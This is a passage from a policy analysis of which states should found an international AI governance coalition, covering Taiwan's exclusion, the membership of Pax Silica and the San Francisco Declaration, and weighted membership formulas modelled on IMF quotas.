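On 15 November ten governments endorsed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a meeting the State Department called Founders Retreat. Taiwan is not among the ten listed in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), but neither are Germany and the Netherlands, so its absence alone proves little. However, the governments proposed working groups on supply chains and on technology security, and the declaration covers AI hardware and leaks of sensitive know-how, as Israel National News' *Israel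 signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes. Decisions on those subjects would affect TSMC more than almost any company in the signing countries.

A year after the launch, Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica and has endorsed its principles, but it has not signed. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, regards this status as intentional. If Washington hoped to soften Beijing's view of the group, it has had little success. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, condemns the November text as the work of an "exclusive small circle" that shuts China out.

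### Two proposals that keep Taiwan off the list

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members of his proposed joint AGI project, hoping to make Chinese membership more likely, but Taiwan could still join later. The draft treaty opens ordinary membership to "economic areas", a term chosen to cover China, the European Union and "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan would buy shares and vote in proportion to them, and Forethought suggests it might get them at a discount in return for providing factories.

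Taiwan would not have the founders' special powers, such as access to the switches that shut down the data centres. TSMC could also join, though without a vote, because the plan admits companies worth more than $1 trillion.

China could not easily keep Taiwan out of this project. Under the draft, a willing applicant is admitted unless the members vote by a two-thirds majority to exclude it. The United States alone has enough votes to block exclusion, so Taiwan's entry would depend on Washington.

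In their draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the rules and accept inspection without signing, as it does for nuclear material. China and the United States would lead the agreement, so a Taiwanese signature would need the approval of China, the government most opposed to it. The nuclear model would allow inspections without settling whether Taiwan is a state.

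The nuclear inspection arrangement would be harder to copy for chips. Scher and colleagues want to track every new AI chip from production onwards, which for most chips means starting in Taiwan. They also give special weight to verification by the United States and China themselves. Taiwan might therefore have to decide whether to admit Chinese inspectors to factories whose methods Chinese chipmakers want to learn. In the nuclear case, the inspectors work for an international agency. Taiwan would probably insist on the same for chips, and China would then have to trust other people's reports about the most important factories covered by the agreement.

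The draft leaves council seats open for other states with leverage over AI. Few states have more leverage than Taiwan, but as a non-signatory it could hardly take one of these seats.

### The argument for leaving Taiwan out

The argument for excluding Taiwan is that the coalition wants China to take part, China would refuse if Taiwan had a seat, and Taiwan will cooperate without one.

Whether a coalition needs China as a member depends on its purpose. A halt to frontier training needs China from the first day. MacAskill would like China to join his project eventually. Belfield's chip agreement could begin without China, and he counts Taiwan among the five participants it needs. A coalition of that kind does not need to exclude Taiwan to get China to join, yet Pax Silica has left Taiwan out. Its members may instead, understandably, be protecting their own relations with Beijing, which would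 suffer if they signed a document beside Taiwan as an equal.

China sits with Taiwan in APEC, the WTO and the Asian Development Bank, so the claim that it would refuse to do so is too broad. Both also belong to the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors, along with the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei", and the word "authorities" allows it to attend without claiming to be a government in Beijing's sense.

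Taiwan obtained all of these places before 2010, when China was weaker and often wanted to enter the same bodies, and its more recent attempts have gone worse. In September 2021 China and Taiwan applied within a week of each other to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that is expressly open to separate customs territories. Four years later the members had not begun negotiations with either. Such a clause does little for Taiwan if members are afraid to apply it.

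On this evidence, China would almost certainly reject Taiwan as a founding state, but might accept it under another name with no privileges that China lacked. Excluding Taiwan completely therefore has less benefit than it would if China rejected any form of Taiwanese participation. For example, if China had a 30 percent chance of joining without Taiwan and a 25 percent chance of joining with Taiwan as a customs territory, exclusion would raise the chance by five percentage points. China also has other reasons to refuse, such as the 52 percent of votes that MacAskill gives the United States, and excluding Taiwan would not remove them.

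There is good evidence that Taiwan would cooperate without a seat. Taiwan has accepted nuclear inspections for more than fifty years, endorsed Pax Silica's principles without joining, and restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC. It also depends on American support against a Chinese attack, which gives Washington great influence in Taipei.

But IAEA inspections of Taiwan's reactors did not stop it from secretly pursuing nuclear weapons. The United States forced Taiwan to end the program in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, had informed the CIA. American pressure worked because Taiwan needed American reactors and fuel. With chips, the dependence is partly reversed, because the United States buys them from Taiwan.

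Taiwan has also begun to use its position in the chip industry. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which was forcing Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, Pretoria. It suspended the limits two days later when South Africa agreed to talk. The dispute was about diplomatic status, which an AI coalition would also be withholding from Taiwan. A year later Taiwanese leaders were presenting the island to trade partners as a reliable, democratic supplier willing to share the benefits of its chip industry with like-minded countries, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026).

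Taiwan would probably go along with modest requests from Washington in any case, but it might not accept larger ones. A halt could remove much of the demand for TSMC's most profitable chips, and a joint project might require a guaranteed share of its output. It would be risky to assume that Taipei would accept such burdens indefinitely under rules it had no part in writing. The Stimson Center finds that American pressure to move factories has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

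### Four ways to include Taiwan

| Option | Taiwan's vote | China's likely response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full seat as a state | Same as other founders | Refusal to join | Most founders do not recognise Taiwan |
| Customs-territory clause | Can be equal | Objection, possibly acceptance | Members may not dare to apply it |
| Side agreement | None | Tolerance, on the nuclear precedent | Taiwan follows rules that others write |
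| Representation through others | None of its own | Approval only if China is the representative | The representative may not control the chips |

A full seat would match Taiwan's importance to the chip supply, but even a coalition without China would struggle to offer one. None of the states that appear in most coalition designs has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Signing a treaty with Taiwan as a state would reverse a policy that most of them have held since the 1970s.

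The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has tried representation through another government. It lets territories that do not conduct their own foreign relations join if the member responsible for them applies on their behalf or agrees to the application. Hong Kong joined that way. Taiwan asked to be a founding member in 2015 but gave up the following year rather than apply through China's finance ministry. Under the same clause in an AI agreement, Beijing would represent factories it does not control. The United States could represent Taiwan more credibly, but it is TSMC's largest market and wants to move production to Arizona, so it would often negotiate against Taiwan's interests.

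A side agreement could work quickly because Washington and Taipei already have the channels for it. It suits a halt led by the United States and China, in which Taiwan could not get a voting seat. Taiwan could ask for the right to attend meetings on chip production, receive inspection reports about its own factories, and reject individual inspectors. If the coalition put these rights into a lasting agreement, China could not end them by withholding an invitation, as it did at the World Health Assembly.

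The WTO's customs-territory clause is the best fit for an agreement on chip exports. Members would have to issue or refuse export licences, which Taiwan does on its own authority. The founders could open membership to any state or separate customs territory with full autonomy over the matters in the agreement, much as the WTO does. Taiwan could then join without China having to recognise it as a state, and it would have a vote on the rules its factories have to follow.

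Fisheries agreements, like trade agreements, can include Taiwan without recognizing it as a state. The commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, which also includes China, admits Taiwan as a "fishing entity". Taiwan agreed in writing to follow the commission's rules and takes part in its decisions. An AI agreement could create a similar term for any authority that controls advanced chip production, so that the authority's commitments would cover inspections as well as exports.

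The order of entry would still matter, because in a body that admits members by consensus, China could block Taiwan permanently if it joined first. The WTO's members avoided this by approving both applications at the same conference, a day apart. If the founders expect to invite China later, they could admit Taiwan under the clause at the start, as the Asian Development Bank in effect did, so that only Taiwan's name would be left to negotiate.

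## Where existing AI coalitions have drawn the line

Governments formed several AI groupings in 2025 and 2026, but none is an AI agency with binding powers, such as the power to inspect a member's data centres or order a developer to stop a training run. Their membership is still useful evidence of which states governments choose when they have to limit who joins. The clearest line between states appeared in an American export rule that never took effect.

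### The eighteen destinations of the diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted the world into three groups. Companies could send advanced AI chips to 18 destinations with few restrictions, and to most other countries up to a quota. They could send almost none to China, Russia and about twenty other countries, most of them under American arms embargoes.

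The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The middle group included all the Gulf's main AI investors, as well as India, Israel and Singapore.

The rule set the quota in "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million points up to the end of 2027, or

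790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000

Each middle-group country's quota, measured in H100-equivalents, was about 0.3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A government that agreed security terms with the United States could double its quota. Approved cloud companies from the United States and the 18 destinations could also build in middle-group countries, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI capacity in any one of them. The Emirates could therefore have hosted many American-owned chips while buying few of their own.

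The list reflected both capability and alliance, but neither explains all of it. It included the five governments with the best claims under the chokepoint test: the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It also included all of America's Five Eyes partners, even New Zealand, which has no important place in the chip supply chain. Ireland and Taiwan were on the list although Ireland is neutral and Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, while nineteen NATO members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, got quotas. Officials also worried that chips might leak to China through third countries, which counted against trading hubs such as Singapore.

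The European Commission objected at once, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. It complained that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

None of the 18 had negotiated the list or signed anything. This made it easy to include Taiwan, because the United States could name it as an export destination without asking France or Germany to sign a document beside it. A coalition needs its members' consent, so it could not include Taiwan this way.

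### How Pax Silica grew

Pax Silica, the Trump administration's grouping, began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Accounts differ on who signed its declaration. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts nine founders, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and dates the signing to 11 December. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* also lists both countries among the states that announced the declaration. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* counts only six signatories and says that Israel, the Netherlands and the Emirates took part without signing.

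The most reliable count is seven signatories. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from an American technology think tank, includes Israel among the seven. So does the Hudson Institute (2026), in its notice of an event the following month with Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative. Hudson also calls Qatar and the Emirates the eighth and ninth signatories, so the Emirates cannot have signed in December. The lists of nine probably confuse attending the summit with signing the declaration. The earlier date may come from a separate agreement that Japan and the United States signed on 11 December, in which Japan welcomed Pax Silica (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

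| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Before the June summit | Finland, Philippines, Sweden | 13 |
| Week of 25 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 22 |
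| By August 2026 | Others | 25 |
| By November 2026 | Others | About 27 |

Sources also disagree on the June total. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Helberg announced 22, which matches the number of names in the table. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of 24. A US official at the summit that week spoke of nine new signatories, according to Focus Taiwan, but the State Department then named ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg had hinted that Italy would join soon, so a late signature could explain the difference.

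### What the founders were to contribute

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no membership criterion. Its signatories want to work with "trusted partners" and "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices", but the text does not define either phrase or specify who decides whether a government fits it. It also has no admission procedure, no votes and no way to expel a member. Its phrases are much more open-ended than the International Atomic Energy Agency's "most advanced", and no board has the job of applying them.

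Each founder nevertheless had something to offer the AI supply chain.

| Founder | Main contribution | Test it might pass |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier developers, chip designers, cloud companies | Developer and compute |
| Japan | Chip materials and equipment | Chokepoint |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Chokepoint; perhaps developer |
| United Kingdom | Arm's processor designs, AI researchers | None clearly |
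| Singapore | Chip factories, a major port, state investment funds | None |
| Israel | Chip design and cybersecurity firms | None |
| Australia | Lithium and rare earths | None |

Only three of the seven had a good claim under any of the three tests. The Netherlands, which had a better claim than most of the seven, attended the summit but signed only six months later.

The State Department had a broader idea of what counted. Its launch statement, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, described countries organising around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets. Almost any country with minerals or gas could claim a place on that basis. Qatar offered energy and capital, while Kazakhstan, Chile and Argentina have minerals. Panama has the canal, and in August the State Department invited bids for a cargo-checking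 system that would begin there, with up to $50 million available, according to Bureaucracy Times.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the State Department had always presented Pax Silica as being about AI more than semiconductors. Carnegie was responding to commentators who asked what kind of group India had joined, some of whom saw it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The membership supports Carnegie's view, at least for the first half of 2026, because a club built to enforce chokepoints would probably not have admitted India four months before the Netherlands.

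Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, described the first members as an American "inner circle" and suggested that newcomers would need industrial relevance and a willingness to align with Washington. Industrial relevance has excluded very few countries. The alignment condition became more explicit in August 2026, when Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter.

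Washington addressed the letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser text from June that commits governments to favour growth over strict AI regulation. According to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), Washington warned in the draft that a government could not belong both to Pax Silica and to "duplicative initiatives" that expected things of their members at odds with American expectations. The draft did not name China, but Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and a new Chinese-led organisation. Reuters could not determine when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change.

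If the United States adopted this condition, it would be the clearest membership rule Pax Silica has had. It would also be easy to apply, since anyone can check whether a government has signed another agreement. But a country could meet it without having any chips, data centres or AI developers.

### The European Union as a signatory

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the European Union on 25 June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden had also signed by the end of that week, so the EU and its member states accounted for six of the 22 signatures.

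Including the EU alongside its own members makes little difference in a declaration without votes, but a founding coalition with votes would have to decide whether to admit both. The World Trade Organization does, and when the EU votes there, it casts only as many votes as it has member states in the organisation, so no country counts twice.

Admitting both the EU and individual member states to an AI agreement would also make practical sense. The Commission enforces the EU's rules on the most capable AI models, so a promise about model testing would need the EU's signature. National governments decide on export licences for chipmaking machines, so the Netherlands would have to sign any promise about lithography machines.

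Some European governments had doubts about joining Pax Silica. France has described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao, and considers it incompatible with the EU's aim of depending less on foreign technology. The Commission replied that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, and it expects new opportunities for European business. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe bargains badly because it lacks a common policy on semiconductors, and that Washington finds a divided Europe easier to handle.

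The declaration gives little support to the French charge, because it obliges nobody to buy American products or follow American rules. The bill before Congress on chipmaking equipment is better evidence for French fears, because it could restrict ASML's sales whether or not the Netherlands belonged to Pax Silica. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that Dutch ministers were in Washington to oppose such restrictions when they announced that their country was joining.

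### The ten governments in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group, made up of the United States and nine partners, went further by endorsing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

In the new text, "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, along with the parts, raw materials and methods needed to make them, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The ten governments agreed to treat economic security as part of national security and to work together against economic coercion and supply disruptions.

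They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. But they did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding restrictions on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

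Pax Silica's funding is equally uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. A government that joined for the investment would have received little by November.

An inner group has therefore formed, at least on paper. The date of joining best explains its membership. The ten members are the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the Emirates and India, which joined in January and February 2026. Finland, Sweden and the Philippines, which joined later but before the June summit, were not included. Israel National News calls all ten founding members of Pax Silica, although three joined after the founding. By calling the meeting a "Founders Retreat", the State Department seems to have moved the cut-off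 for founder status from December to February without publishing a rule.

Capability explains the choice less well. The Netherlands and Germany were missing, while Qatar was present despite having no frontier developer, few AI chips and no chokepoint in chip production. Alliances don't explain it well either, since only four of the nine partners (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) have mutual defence treaties with the United States. Those four are also the only partners that were on the Biden administration's list of 18.

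The inner group may soon grow. The Financial Times reported, according to 凤凰网, that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign within the week. If all four did, the group would have 14 members, and the first ten would have joined only a few days before the rest. Their advantage would be larger if they had already settled the working groups' leadership and agenda by then. Some EU members were already worried that the American rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

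China condemned the declaration the day after the signing. A foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common property of humanity and said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. Helberg defended the group to the Financial Times, saying that chip designs, chipmaking machines and the ports the chips ship from may all be in different countries, which makes their security a shared responsibility. In August, an American official had answered the complaint about choosing sides, telling Reuters that a government could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology network while joining a Chinese plan to build another.

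Helberg explains why the United States needs partners, but not why it needs these nine in particular. If the aim is to protect the places where chip designs and machines come from, the Netherlands and Taiwan should have been among the first governments included. The Chinese criticism applies more to the San Francisco meeting than to Pax Silica as a whole, which by then had about 27 members, including one that also belonged to China's organisation.

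### Open membership in Shanghai

President Xi Jinping launched that organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026, and 29 states signed up. Membership is open, with no test of capability. China used the launch to promote its open-weight models as an alternative to American technology.

An open membership rule suits a body for sharing AI because such a body has no reason to turn away countries that lack the technology. It also lets China easily contrast its approach with Washington's. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, Qi and Yin (2026), who work for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quote Chinese observers who describe the American approach as coercive and China's as open and practical.

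But open entry does not make the members equal. China called the meeting and has the frontier developers whose models the others want to use. By August it was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to AsiaOne. If China imposed those limits, a state could belong to the organisation and still have no right to use the models it joined for.

The organisation would also be a poor starting point for a halt to frontier training. Kazakhstan was the only country known by August to belong to both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica. The United States, Japan and South Korea were therefore outside the Chinese organisation, as were the Netherlands and Germany. China could use it to reach agreement with many governments, but not with any of the other states that could stop frontier development or block the supply of advanced chips.

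### A format of two, and a group with neither

In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Only these two states would pass a strict developer test or a 5 percent compute test, though neither government needed such a test to recognize the other's importance.

The dialogue also seems inconsistent with the previous month's draft letter. Washington could fairly reply that talking to a rival differs from joining its organisation. But a smaller partner under pressure to choose a side might ask why only the United States may deal with both.

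The bilateral format avoids almost every difficulty over membership. Washington and Beijing do not have to rank South Korea, decide what to call Taiwan, or weigh the Gulf states' money against the Netherlands' lithography machines. But they cannot commit anyone else. If they agreed to limit chip exports to some third country, they would still need the Netherlands to control its machines and Taiwan to control its factories.

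The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), produced at a conference in Paris on 9 November, lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign, but nine companies did, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

The companies promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. This got round the developer test by linking the group to two leading American developers without including their government. The link is weak because Google and the Chinese developers did not sign, and none of the nine governments could compel OpenAI to stop a training run in Texas.

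### Capability, alliance and willingness to sign

Seven governments have a reasonable claim to be AI powers under at least one of the three tests: the United States, China and the five chip suppliers (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan). Existing AI coalitions differ greatly in how many of the seven they include.

| Grouping | Size | AI powers included | AI powers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
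| Diffusion rule's favoured list | 18, chosen by the United States | Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | China |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 7 | Japan, South Korea, United States | China, Germany, Netherlands, Taiwan |
| Pax Silica, June 2026 | 22 or 23 | Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United States | China, Taiwan |
| San Francisco Declaration, first signatories | 10 | Japan, South Korea, United States | China, Germany, Netherlands, Taiwan |
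| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 | China | The other six |
| US–China dialogue | 2 | China, United States | The five suppliers |
| Paris Declaration | 9 states | Japan, Netherlands | The other five |

Capability matters most where a single government draws up the list or where the two largest powers talk only to each other. Groups that invite states to sign on have included more states with weak claims under the tests. These groups, even American-led ones choosing among countries friendly to the United States, have also left out strong candidates.

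The Dutch case shows the effect of willingness. ASML's monopoly was as strong in December 2025 as in June 2026, but by June the Dutch government had become ready to sign. Taiwan's case shows that willingness is not always enough, since its disputed status has kept it off the list of signatories.

Loose alignment with the United States explains membership of the American-led groups better than formal alliance does. India and the Emirates have taken part without a defence treaty with Washington, while Canada, a treaty ally and intelligence partner, was only a guest in December and was not among the signatories announced in June. Even alignment has been flexible, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation soon afterwards.

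These texts also don't require any government to refuse a sale, admit an inspector or limit a training run. A binding chip agreement would require the Netherlands to give up revenue and the Emirates to open their data centres to inspectors, so their signatures on Pax Silica are weak evidence that either would agree.

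## Combining the tests into a workable rule

Each of the three tests leaves out a state that another would include, so founders who want both the states that train frontier models and those that supply the chips have to combine tests. They could admit any state that passes at least one test, admit only states that pass all three, or give each state a weighted score and set a pass mark.

The table below applies each rule to ten states, with these cut-offs:

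- **Developer:** a developer under the state's legal control has a model no more than twelve months behind the best.
- **Compute:** at least 5 percent of the world's AI chips are on the state's territory.
- **Chokepoint:** losing all the state's supplies would hold back most frontier chip production for more than three years.
- **Score:** the state gets at least 5 points out of 100 when the three tests have equal weight. The inputs are illustrative and appear in a later table.

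| State | Developer | Compute | Chokepoint | Any one test | All three tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | In | In | 50.7, in |
| China | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | In | Doubtful | 15.0, in |
| Netherlands | No | No | Yes | In | Out | 8.5, in |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes | In | Out | 7.0, in |
| Japan | No | No | Probably | Probably in | Out | 6.3, in |
| South Korea | Doubtful | No | Possibly | Possibly in | Out | 5.5, in |
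| France | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful | Out | 1.2, out |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | Out | Out | 0.8, out |
| United Arab Emirates | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful | Out | 0.7, out |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | Out | Out | 0.2, out |

Admitting states that pass any one test suits a coalition that wants to stop something, because a state left outside can defeat the effort with only one kind of power. It is doubtful whether France and the Emirates qualify, but only because nobody has measured on a common scale how far their best models lag. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a state as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. None of the 19 governments it compares passes, including France,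 the Emirates, Japan and South Korea. Under that definition, France and the Emirates would be out, and South Korea's place would depend entirely on its memory chips.

If states must pass all three tests, only the United States qualifies, unless China's refined minerals count as a chokepoint. If they must pass only two, the United States and China would qualify, as would South Korea if it passed both of its uncertain tests. The Netherlands would not qualify under either rule, although its machines are the hardest product in the supply chain to replace.

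Moving a cut-off can matter as much as changing the rule. If the chokepoint cut-off rose from three years to ten, Taiwan and Japan would probably drop out of the group of states that pass at least one test. If the compute cut-off fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, the United Arab Emirates might join it.

### The IMF quota formula

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has long experience with a weighted score. Each member has a quota, which sets how much it pays in and most of its voting power. Since 2008 the formula for a member's calculated share has been

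(0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. GDP is a weighted average of GDP at market exchange rates (60 percent) and GDP adjusted for local prices (40 percent). Openness covers payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100.

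Raising shares to the power of 0.95 narrows the differences between members. If one member's raw share is 100 times another's, its calculated share is only about 79 times as large. An AI coalition could use this method to make voting weights less unequal, but not to decide how members rank, because it never changes their order.

The formula guides negotiations without settling them. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, compare calculated shares with the ones members actually hold:

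| Member | Calculated share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.8% | 17.4% |
| China | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| Japan | 4.3% | 6.5% |

In 1944 the major economies agreed on shares first, and the negotiators then chose variables and weights that would reproduce them. In later reviews, the IMF distributed about 70 percent of new quotas in proportion to old ones, which preserved existing shares. In December 2023 it approved a 50 percent increase and distributed all of it that way. Members were slow to complete even this change. Yaregal (2026) reported in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* that the IMF had moved the deadline for their consent to 15 November 2026.

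The American veto explains much of the delay. Changes to quotas need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has 16.5 percent. If members followed the formula strictly, the American share would fall to 13.99 percent and the veto would disappear. Colodenco and her co-authors want more votes for developing countries, but they too choose weights with the result in mind, since they consider only reforms that keep the American and European vetoes and do not give China one.

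In April 2026 the IMF's members were still working on a new quota formula. The IMF (2026) has published principles under which formulas should guide quota shares together with "other considerations deemed relevant by the membership", and no single review should change a member's share excessively.

### A small AI version

An AI score could use shares of the world total in the same way. The first three columns of figures below are illustrative inputs. The American and Chinese compute shares follow Epoch AI's estimates, and the rest are rough guesses. Countries outside the table hold the remaining shares of compute and chokepoints. The last four columns show the scores with equal weights, then with 60 percent on each input in turn and 20 percent on each of the other two.

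| State | Development | Compute | Chokepoints | Equal weights | 60% development | 60% compute | 60% chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 72 | 20 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 59.2 | 38.4 |
| China | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 15.1 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 1 | 20 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| Japan | 1 | 3 | 15 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
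| South Korea | 5 | 1.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| France | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

South Korea ranks third when development has the most weight and sixth under the other three sets of weights. China falls from second to fourth when chokepoints have the most weight. With a pass mark of 5, Taiwan and Japan drop out under the development weights. Under the compute weights, Taiwan and South Korea drop out and Japan scores exactly 5.

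The same six states lead under all four sets of weights. No choice of weights could bring in France, Britain or either Gulf state, because none of them has an input above 2. This result is only as reliable as the inputs, and the chokepoint figures are the weakest. Liu and Turobov record which countries take part in each of 137 elements of the AI supply chain, but they count each element as one position, so a monopoly on EUV machines would add no more to a country's total than being one of several suppliers of helium.

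Stated weights can also mislead. *Ratings and Rankings*, a statistical study of country indexes, finds that an input's real influence often differs from its stated weight, and that developers usually cannot correct this by adjusting the weights. In the AI version with equal weights, chokepoints make up a third of the formula but almost all of the Dutch score.

Multiplying the inputs instead of adding them would change the result more. A geometric average multiplies the three inputs and takes the cube root, so a zero on any input gives a total of zero. This is similar to requiring a state to pass all three tests. The Netherlands and Taiwan would both score zero, and South Korea would come third with 4.2. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reports a check of its own country rankings, in which using geometric averages was among the changes that moved countries most.

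A founding rule that used broader measures of national power, including participation in international AI governance, would count Taiwan's past exclusion as a reason to exclude it again. Schwab and colleagues scored their 19 governments on six equally weighted groups of indicators, including defence and diplomacy, to check that their sample was varied. France came first with 8.15 out of 10 and Taiwan thirteenth with 5.07, although Taiwan led on resources, computing and chips. Taiwan scored zero for participation in international AI governance, which its disputed status limits. Without that zero, its average would have been 6.76, enough for sixth place.

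The OECD's *Composite Indicators of Country Performance* warns that combined scores can be "misleading and easily manipulated". A more basic objection for a founding coalition is that a score treats different kinds of power as interchangeable. A state with enough data centres could make up for having no chokepoint, but a coalition that needs lithography machines cannot use data centres instead. A score is better suited to dividing votes or costs among members than to deciding which states the coalition needs.

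### How thresholds age

A number that seems demanding at the founding can become easy within two years. If world compute keeps growing about 3.3 times a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a state that holds 5 percent and adds nothing will have

5 / 3.3 ≈ 1.5 percent

a year later. Suppose the founders had required 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the rough world total of 44 million in July 2026. The table assumes that the United States keeps 72 percent of the total.

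| Date | World total | Share represented by 2.2 million | Most other states that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 44 million | 5% | 5 |
| July 2027 | 145 million | 1.5% | 18 |
| July 2028 | 479 million | 0.5% | 60 |

A cut-off based on shares avoids this problem, since no more than twenty states can ever hold 5 percent each. However, a member would have to more than triple its chips every year to keep its place, which would be perverse in a coalition formed to slow AI development. The coalition could fix members' status on the day the limits take effect, to protect those that stop buying chips.

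Regular reviews leave more room for judgement, but they have to be frequent. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years. If world compute grew 3.3 times a year, it would grow almost 400-fold in that time. A yearly count with some protection against small changes would be more suitable. For example, a state might enter at 5 percent and leave only after two counts in a row below 3 percent.

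The treaty could also raise a fixed bar automatically, but a growth rate written into the text could soon be wrong. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate while the bar rose 3.3 times a year, a bar that started at 5 percent of the total would reach 11.5 percent after three years, and China, with about 10 percent, would fail. Tying the bar to each year's measured total would avoid this error, though it would give whoever measures the total some power over membership.

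### Buying, announcing and lobbying

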